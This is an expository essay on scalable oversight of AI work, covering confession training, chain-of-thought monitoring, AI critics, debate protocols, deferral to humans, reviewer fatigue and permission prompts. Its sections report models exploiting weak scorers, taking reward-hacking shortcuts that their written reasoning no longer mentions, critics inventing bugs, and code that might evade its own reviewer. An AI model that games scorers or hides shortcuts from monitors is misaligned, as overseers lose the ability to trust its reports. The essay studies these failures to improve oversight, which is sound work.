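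OpenAI argues that the method works because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the scorer. In a follow-up post that Willison (2026) quotes, Barak, Wu and two colleagues at OpenAI compare confessing to calling an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds. In an experiment that supports this argument, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the scorer's weaknesses in its answers, which scored better while becoming less accurate. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because it used little data and computing power.

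As models improve, their confessions could become less useful to supervisors even if they stay equally accurate. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Suppose a model confesses to 90% of its shortcuts and falsely confesses in 5% of tasks where it takes none. Two-thirds of its confessions are true if it takes shortcuts in 10% of tasks, but only about 15% are true if it takes them in 1%. Supervisors may then learn to ignore the confessions.

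### A training run at Google

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of *reward hacking*, scoring well in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that the written reasoning can be incomplete. In October 2026, Google published evidence that training can make it less complete.

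Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

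Google's results give no sign that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, although anyone judging by its reasoning would have thought it was taking far fewer. If shortcuts rose in line with the features that accompany them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the reasoning did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

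*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The confession method follows the same principle by keeping the reward for an honest report separate from the reward for the work. Neither precaution guarantees that a model will disclose everything. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

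A company could make the same mistake without training its agents. If it replaced the agents that reported the most problems, it would end up with agents that reported fewer problems but did not necessarily make fewer mistakes.

### Errors without a flag

Flags direct attention to some claims and away from others. If supervisors treat every unflagged claim as approved, they will accept the system's confident mistakes, which may be the most harmful ones. Such mistakes are common. They made up just over half of the AI fact-checker's errors in the Google DeepMind study.

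In the hundred-claims example, a supervisor who checks only flagged claims misses the three of ten errors that have no flag. Random checks would catch an average of 0.54 of those three, but only 1.26 of the seven flagged errors, compared with 6.3 when the supervisor follows the flags. Following the flags therefore prevents more harm than checking at random unless an unflagged error is more than about nine times as damaging as a flagged one. This can happen when a system assigns low confidence to trivial details and high confidence to something important, so an interface that ranks claims should consider possible damage as well as confidence.

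This calculation assumes that the supervisor would otherwise check at random. Flags could hurt a supervisor who reads everything, by making them skim what they used to read closely. The experiments on hedges and code show little sign of this. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when a wrong answer had no hedge, people who saw general hedges on other answers did about as well (32.8%) as people whose AI never hedged (33.0%). Those who saw first-person hedges did better (43.6%), perhaps because doubt about some answers made them more careful with all of them.

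In the code study, marking likely edits apparently did not make programmers less willing to change the rest of the code. They kept 87.1% of the unmarked tokens, and the published averages imply that programmers without marks kept about 87% of the tokens that would have remained unmarked. The study's lower figure of 79.3% for programmers without marks covers all tokens, including the faulty code that the marks would have pointed out. In one problem, removing a marked zero was enough to pass the tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of nine people with these marks submitted that incomplete fix, as did two of eleven without marks. The people with marks submitted it sooner, which could be a sign of overreliance, but the numbers are too small to tell.

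Both experiments were short, and the hedges in Kim's experiment were random, so participants had no reason to trust an answer more because it had no hedge. If flags were informative, people would learn over weeks that unflagged items are usually fine. The research on rare targets suggests that they would then become worse at noticing the unflagged items that are wrong.

The display can at least avoid encouraging supervisors to assume that unflagged claims are correct. It could give these claims a label such as "not checked" instead of the green ticks that probably misled people in the browser-agent study. Supervisors can also check a random sample of unflagged claims.

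A second signal helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. OpenAI found that when its model did not confess to a violation, it was nearly always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model is also likely to be confident in those cases. For example, an agent that misread the aquarium's price list would not know it had anything to confess and would have little reason to doubt its answer. Flagging that error would require checking the answer against the price list without relying on the agent's view of its own work.

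## AI critics that search for errors on the supervisor's behalf

A second AI system could open the aquarium's price list, compare it with the agent's figures and report the mismatch. Such a system is a *critic*, and its written statement of what is wrong with an output is a *critique*. A critique describes the fault and where it is, which can make the claim much quicker to check than if it were only flagged as doubtful.

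### Finding a flaw and confirming it

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". An AI critic pointed out that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can confirm this in seconds by thinking of a folder called /safedir2. To notice the problem without help, they would have to read the whole function and think about how to attack it.

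In the hundred-claims example, a supervisor spent an hour on 20 flagged claims, 7 of them wrong, and caught 6.3 errors. Suppose a critic objects to the same 20 claims and quotes evidence for each objection, so settling each objection takes 1 minute instead of 3. If the supervisor still recognises 9 errors in 10, they catch the same 6.3 errors in 20 minutes. They can spend the other 40 minutes on full checks of 13 unflagged claims, which would catch about 0.4 more errors.

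An AI critic saves the supervisor no effort if confirming a flaw takes as much work as finding it, for example when an objection to one line makes sense only to someone who understands the whole program. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with an AI judge, notes that checking is much harder when the judge has to work out the answer independently than when there is a single faulty step to find.

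A critic can also invent a flaw. The supervisor then wastes effort looking for it and may reject correct work if the objection is persuasive.

A critic built from the same model as the author may have the same blind spots. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had small models read two of their own answers to a question, criticise them and answer again. One model, Qwen2.5 14B, was right 98.4% of the time when both earlier answers were right, 55.5% when one was, and 1.1% when neither was. The last figure is low partly because questions that a model gets wrong twice are harder for it. Even so, a supervisor who relied on this critic would almost never learn of the model's consistent mistakes.

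### Two early critics

In 2022, OpenAI researchers tested whether critiques help people find flaws in short summaries. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labellers to list everything wrong with a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some labellers also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. To measure what people missed, the team had other labellers write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. For these summaries, the results were:

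| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Labellers found more flaws per minute with critiques. They took only slightly longer, mainly because they wrote more. The figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39. Even with critiques, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

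The models also seemed to detect some bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues compared how well each model judged whether an answer had a flaw with how well it described the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap closed as models grew. If a critic judges an answer to be flawed but can't explain why, an interface could still flag the answer.

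Two years later, McAleese's team at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, aiming for bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether each had caught the inserted bug. The team trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

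CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors working without AI help, who took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63% of the time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than those working alone.

CriticGPT's main drawback was that it invented bugs. It invented fewer than ChatGPT but far more than people did, and McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments removed some of the false ones, so the combined critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

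CriticGPT also looked for problems in mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. People reviewed the answers it objected to alongside its critiques, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. About three in four objections did not reveal a serious problem.

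AI critics did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult programming competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. The team had generated many programs to find one that solved each problem, but used only one critique per program. The critics could not spot the bugs.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI was running an AI critic on every internal *pull request* (a proposed change to shared code). The critic also reviewed more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the critic can read the whole codebase and run code, whereas earlier tools often had access only to the changed lines. This helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms.

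A reviewer's *precision* is the share of its reported problems that are real, and its *recall* is the share of real problems that it reports. A reviewer told to report everything it suspects has higher recall but lower precision. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall because developers stop using tools that raise too many false alarms. It favors recall over precision in the automated checks it uses to train coding models, where a false alarm takes up nobody's time.

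The reviewer should show a finding only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost to the developer:

value = *P*(correct) × saving − cost of verification − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that verifying a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. A comment with a 70% chance of being correct, about a bug that would take an hour to fix later, is worth showing:

0.7 × 60 − 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 34 minutes

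A comment with a 50% chance of being correct, about a problem that would take only 5 minutes to fix later, is not:

0.5 × 5 − 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −7.5 minutes

Even if the reviewer were certain about the 5-minute problem, reporting it would save no time overall. The one-hour bug is worth reporting if the chance that it is real exceeds about 21%. A comment with a 10% chance of preventing ten hours of work would be worth 46 minutes. A reviewer that reported only what it was sure of would therefore leave out some of its most valuable findings.

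Verifying a comment can take much longer than 5 minutes. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes several comments that seemed wrong at first and proved right only after an hour's investigation. A developer who spent only five minutes on one of these comments would have dismissed a real bug. If verification takes an hour, a comment with a 70% chance of being correct has to save at least 90 minutes to be worth checking. Since the reviewer can run code, it could shorten verification by attaching an input that makes the program fail.

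Authors changed the code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of precision, since authors may leave a real but trivial problem unfixed, or make an unnecessary change because OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can do it for them.

The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. People changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer works about equally well on both kinds of code. The gap could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms about AI-written code, or that people fix fewer of the real problems it finds in code they didn't write.

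In a separate test, the team gave the reviewer less computing power and measured how many known bugs it still found. It found many of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code, but its performance fell faster on AI-written code. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not measure how many bugs both the reviewer and people miss. Such bugs are a particular concern because Codex's author and reviewer are the same underlying model. Training could also teach the model to write code that gets past its own review. If so, fewer reported problems would not necessarily mean fewer real ones, as in Google's training run.

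### When people treat a clean review as a guarantee

Trębacz reports that developers have started to rely on the reviewer and may assume that code is safe to release if it has no objections. Suppose that 10 of 100 pull requests contain a serious bug, that authors catch half of these by reading the code, and that the AI reviewer catches 60%:

| Who checks | Serious bugs that get through |
|---|---|
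| Author only | 5 |
| Author and AI reviewer | 2 |
| AI reviewer only, because the author stops reading | 4 |

The figure of 2 assumes that the author and the reviewer miss bugs independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, more get through. If authors stop reading, most of the benefit disappears. If the reviewer also catches only 40% of the bugs, 6 get through, more than before OpenAI introduced the reviewer.

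Favouring precision makes this problem worse because the reviewer withholds its lower-confidence findings. Developers have more reason to believe the comments it does make, but a review with no comments is weaker evidence that the code is correct. Developers may still trust such a review, much as supervisors may come to trust unflagged claims.

OpenAI says that fewer pull requests now need bug fixes after release, which suggests that the reviewer has helped overall. That measure excludes bugs that nobody has found yet. As with untested requirements, the interface could list what the reviewer did not examine, such as a payment system it could not run.

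### Narrowing a dispute to one point

If a supervisor can't tell whether a critique is right, the AI system that did the work can respond to it, and the critic can reply. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version of this called *debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate how a debate might proceed with a large pull request:

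1. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coding system goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewing system disputes one step, claiming that a library (code written by someone else) doesn't behave as the coding system says.
4. The coding system cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewing system replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.

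The judge now only has to look up which version is in use, which takes much less time than understanding the pull request. But the answer settles only this objection. If the reviewing system missed a more serious bug elsewhere, the judge would not find out.

### How many judgments a debate needs

Researchers have proved how little a judge needs to examine under ideal conditions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider calculations made up of simple logical operations. One system writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one that it says is wrong. The judge reads the number of the disputed operation, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* operations, this takes at most:

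log₂(*s*) + 3 bits

The judge reads about 23 bits for a computation of a million operations, and about 33 for a billion. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also measures the judge's effort in bits read rather than minutes spent, and a person can assess a logical operation much more easily than a claim about a contract.

An earlier result, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), covers tasks that depend on human judgment. In the paper's example, a researcher asks an AI system to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The system excludes one study as badly designed and predicts that 75% of human raters would agree. If a second system disputes this, raters consider only the decision to exclude the study. The first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

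The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to do the task, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the task. The proof relies on four main assumptions:

1. The AI system can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time.
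2. Both systems can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
3. Small changes in people's judgments would not greatly change the final answer.
4. People's judgment of the disputed step is the right standard.

The third assumption applies when people's judgments vary. A number *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to those judgments. If the chance of a "yes" on each question shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end shifts by less than *K* points. The number of judgments needed is proportional to *K*², so it is the same for a ten-page contract as for a thousand-page one with the same *K*. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, about 20 million judgments of the disputed step are needed. Proofs often use much larger constants than would be needed in practice, but the result does not show that a handful of judgments would be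 enough.

These judgments take place during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that people who later use the trained system trust its output unless the second system objects. The theory gives conditions under which people would be justified in trusting a review that finds no errors, but OpenAI's code reviewer doesn't come with proof that it meets them.

### Flaws that neither side can find

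Writing out every step of an argument can take a lot of work. In a *recursive* debate, the author splits a claim into smaller ones and expands only those that the opponent disputes. This creates the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies alternatives to debate that use a single AI system, describes the problem as a flawed argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

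Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. To support this, it divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which could take impractically long on any computer. If the honest debater has to pick one range to dispute, it will probably pick one where its opponent's claim is true, and lose.

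In prover-estimator debate, the *prover* still splits the claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the *estimator*, only has to assign each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater can identify it, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can gain little by disputing any of these estimates, so the estimator can win without finding the false claim.

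The 2025 paper proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computation. An honest prover can also win, provided that it can answer every smaller question and its argument is *stable*. Stability limits how much doubt about the smaller claims can affect the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, then:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

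The lower *ρ* is, the more stable the argument. In a chain of 20 steps that all have to be right, *ρ* is 20, so a 1% doubt about each step could mean a 20% doubt about the conclusion. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, *ρ* is only 4. To avoid accepting obfuscated arguments, the method also rejects some correct arguments that are too fragile.

The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each stage. With ten claims, this factor is about a billion. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors fixed by changing the definition of stability.

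These proofs also depend on reliable human judges. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, calls systematic human error a major problem for debate, because a dishonest system could steer the dispute towards questions people tend to get wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that when a person checks an answer directly, designers need to know how often the check would pass a false claim and how often people carry it out incorrectly.

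### Debates with human judges

Researchers usually test debate against *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for a single answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates did not help judges in early experiments. Debate later outperformed consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

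Consultancy is easy to beat because experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems are often right far more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) therefore compared assisted oversight with letting people freely consult a capable model. In two studies, the extra assistance gave no overall advantage. The paper reports no known published test with human judges in which assisted oversight had beaten open consultation with a modern frontier model.

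Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects. In the debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate would take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The team balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the general subject.

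| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is unlikely to be due to chance. But 57.6% is 53 of 92 people, which is not reliably better than guessing between two statements. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Voting did better but required several people to read each debate, and group discussion afterwards brought no further improvement.

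People's confidence was more informative after the debate. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone who had read a debate in the individual and group conditions. A supervisor could therefore accept high-confidence judgments and ask for a second opinion on the rest, although only 28% of judgments met that threshold.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were much more accurate than the people even before reading a debate. In the Google DeepMind study, a one-turn debate did not help people. Some of the difference between that result and this study's may come from the questions, since Carro's team deliberately chose subjects that many people were mistaken about.

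*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the AI system, but every method did worse as the AI system became stronger.

### Critiques of critiques

If critiques are too hard to check, another critic can review them. Wen and colleagues tested this with 32 university graduates, first without AI. Some answered exam questions. Others read two people's answers and wrote a critique that included their own answer. A third group also read two critiques before writing theirs.

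On school maths questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for people working alone to 82.5% for those who read two answers and 90.6% for those who also read two critiques. All three groups took about 15 minutes per question. However, each judgment in the last group drew on about 74 minutes of work by five people. Groups of five who answered separately and voted spent about as much time in total and were right 81.8% of the time. On a civil service exam, people who read the answers and critiques beat voting by only about two percentage points.

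The method saves more human effort if AI writes the earlier layers. In a second experiment, the same people answered harder maths and English questions with help from two versions of the Qwen2.5 model. Averaged over both subjects and both models, the results were:

| What people saw | Right answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 39% | 22.8 |
| Two AI answers | 62% | 20.6 |
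| AI answers and critiques | 64% | 19.7 |
| AI answers, critiques and critiques of the critiques | 64% | 18.2 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques raised the number of right answers by six out of 256, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it by one. Both changes are too small to be good evidence of an effect. The extra layers may have saved some time, since people who saw all of them got about 2.1 questions right per hour, compared with 1.8 for those who saw only the answers.

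## Choosing what a person sees and when

A critique can make a check faster, but a supervisor who can't check everything in the time available still has to choose what to check. The fourth premise in the case for effort-saving interfaces is that designers can steer this choice towards the errors that matter. An interface can rank the items, send only some of them to a person, or time its interruptions.

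### Ranking by the loss a check prevents

A check is worth making when *p* × *L* × *d* is more than *c*. If there isn't time for every worthwhile check, the supervisor should start with those that prevent the most loss per minute:

priority = (*p* × *L* × *d*) / *c*

Suppose a 1-minute check exposes an error 8 times in 10. A flagged claim has a 35% chance of being wrong, and an error in it would take an hour to fix, so checking it saves 16.8 minutes on average. Checking an unflagged claim with the same fix time but a 3.75% chance of being wrong saves only 1.8 minutes. But if an error in the unflagged claim would take ten hours to fix, checking it saves 18 minutes. The unflagged claim should then come first, even though it is much more likely to be right.

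The same reasoning completes the example of the report with 100 claims, in which the AI system flags 20 claims, 7 of them wrong, and the other 80 contain 3 errors. Using the same 1-minute checks, which rely on the quotation beside each claim, the supervisor spends an hour on the 20 flagged claims and then 40 of the others, chosen at random:

errors caught = 7 × 0.8 + 3 × (40 / 80) × 0.8 = 5.6 + 1.2 = 6.8

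If the supervisor strikes out these errors, about 3.4% of the remaining claims are wrong, compared with 8.4% after an hour of full checks on random claims.

Now suppose that two of the ten errors would do serious damage, and that the system flagged neither. Each of these plans takes an hour:

| Plan | Errors caught | Serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks of 20 random claims | 1.8 | 0.36 |
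| Quick checks of 60 random claims | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Full checks of the 20 flagged claims | 6.3 | 0 |
| Quick checks of the 20 flagged claims, then 40 others | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Quick checks of 10 high-stakes claims, the 20 flagged claims, then 30 others | 7.5 | 1.6 |

Checking only the flagged claims finds neither serious error. The mixed plan finds 0.8 on average, slightly fewer than random quick checks, because it covers half of the unflagged claims instead of 60%. The last plan assumes that only ten unflagged claims are on subjects where an error would be serious, such as drug doses and legal deadlines. Both serious errors are then among those ten claims, so the supervisor checks those claims first. This doubles the number of serious errors caught, because it uses information about potential damage that the system's confidence doesn't provide. But if the serious errors were omissions behind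 genuine quotations, none of the quick checks would expose them.

### When the AI system should hand over

Some systems decide certain items themselves and send the rest to a person. In *selective classification*, the system decides an item when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The idea goes back to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. The share of items the system decides alone is its *coverage*. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually means fewer errors among the items the system decides.

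Selective classification doesn't consider whether the person would do any better. *Learning to defer* compares the two. In the standard version, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, take from earlier work by Mozannar and Sontag, the system hands over an item when:

*P*(person is right) ≥ *P*(AI's best answer is right)

Suppose a system has to decide what to do with three X-rays:

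| X-ray | AI right | Person right | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chest image | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| Possible hairline fracture | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Badly blurred image | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

A system that used only its own confidence would hand over the blurred image first, although the person would do worse on it than the system. The learning-to-defer rule would hand over the other two. If the person has time for only one, they should get the possible fracture, where their judgment adds most. When Google DeepMind routed low-confidence sentences to human raters, accuracy improved because the raters, as a group, did better than the AI on those sentences.

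*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) assigns cases within each expert's workload limit and treats some mistakes as more serious than others. It assumes that each expert's error rate stays constant, but real experts' error rates vary. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning.

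Mou and colleagues therefore treat the person's accuracy as changing over a session. If someone is right about a type of image 90% of the time early on and 80% later, a system that is 85% confident should hand the image over early in the session and decide for itself later. They tested this on the recorded answers of three people who had each labelled 200 photographs. Compared with a method that ignored time, theirs raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations based on the same people, most of the gain came from learning when each person's accuracy usually fell, and feedback on their recent answers added little. A system that rarely hands anything over also gets little feedback, so it may not detect that a tired person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending the person an item to check.

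The system's own choices may also tire the reviewer. Every item it hands over adds to the person's workload, so an easy item now can reduce accuracy on a hard one later. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that accounts for this. In simulations with four sets of images, FALCON was generally more accurate than four other methods at every level of coverage. But the simulated people tired along the same kind of curve that FALCON was trained on, and they never recovered within a session.

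### Several agents and one person

When agents work in parallel, several may need answers from the same person at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two coding agents stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If only the person can answer, neither agent has other work to do, and both answers take equally long, the person should first answer the question whose delay would do more harm.

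Scheduling questions is more complicated when agents can search old records for the answer or work on other parts of the task. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, since the person can answer while it continues. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each agent separately is always best, because the right order depends on all the waiting questions. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 artificial cases, its average penalty was 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and never gets tired.

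A simpler approach is to limit the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of one to three questions per session with eight language models doing customer service and shopping tasks. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions. The paper counted each question as 1 unit of attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was not worth asking. The limits reduced the attention used by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Having the agents compare each question with the user's earlier answers reduced the attention used by another 13%.

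A language model played the users in these tests, so no person had to answer the agent's questions. But human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and they agreed with the measure 75% of the time on which took more effort. Losing up to 14% of the score may be acceptable when an agent is choosing groceries. A limit that stopped an agent from asking before it deleted a database would be harder to justify, and the study exempted confirmations that the rules of the task required.

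### A model of a tiring reviewer

Sending more actions to a person can let more dangerous ones through if the extra reviews tire the person enough. Turan modelled this with the same 125 agent actions that the simulated reviewers had labelled. An automatic guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It *escalated* actions, meaning that it sent them to a person, when their score reached a threshold. With *n* for the number of reviews so far and *C* for the reviewer's capacity, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is:

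reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each review until the 65th, after which the reviewer stops only one dangerous action in five. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should never have run. For each capacity, this table shows the escalation rate that let the fewest through:

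| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 47 dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates everything, compared with about 35 when it escalates 64%. Escalating everything prevents the guard from approving dangerous actions by itself, but gives the reviewer 125 actions to judge instead of 80. By the formula, the reviewer's average reliability falls from about 65% to 49%, and the additional dangerous actions the reviewer misses outnumber those the guard would have approved.

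Turan tested no real reviewers and assumed both that reviewers tire and how fast. If their reliability stayed constant, escalating every action would always let the fewest dangerous ones through. When Turan analyzed the guard without reviewer fatigue, escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss. The model shows what follows if reviewers tire this quickly, but it isn't evidence that they do or that 64% is a good target.

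The model also overestimates reviewers' initial accuracy by treating it as perfect, whereas most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even early in the session. It underestimates their later accuracy by leaving out recovery, which participants in vigilance experiments showed after a break. An organisation would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes with workload before using such a model to set a limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk and tracking how long requests wait for approval.

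### What Claude Code's users approve

Claude Code asks its users about nearly everything. According to Anthropic, they approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote such a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips permission prompts.

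People who write these rules are deciding, crudely, how to use their limited effort. A rule that allows every Python command removes the prompt for deleting a folder along with the prompt for printing a date.

The gap between commands and plans could mean that people examine plans more carefully, or that plans give them more to disagree with. Approval rates alone can't show which explanation is right. If people rarely reject acceptable items, the rejection rate is roughly the share of items that are unacceptable multiplied by the share of those that people notice. A 3% rejection rate would fit users who notice every problem when 3% of commands are unacceptable, but also users who notice only a third of the problems when 9% are unacceptable.

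Users probably have more to disagree with in a plan than in a command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan covers choices that users want to make themselves, so they may reject an error-free plan because they prefer another approach. A command usually carries out a choice they have already made or left to Claude.

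Users may also examine plans more carefully. A plan comes before the work begins, is written for people to read, and covers many later steps, so one check can affect more of the outcome. Someone or something still has to check what the agent does.

### Automated approval

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second AI system approve most of the actions that users used to approve themselves. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, and in October announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an early version sorted actions into three tiers:

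1. Claude can read and search files without review, since this changes nothing. It can also take actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Claude can edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect the changes later and undo them.
3. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The first two tiers contain actions with a low *L* in the ranking formula. Auto mode also sets aside users' broad rules, so the commands those rules cover go to the classifier too.

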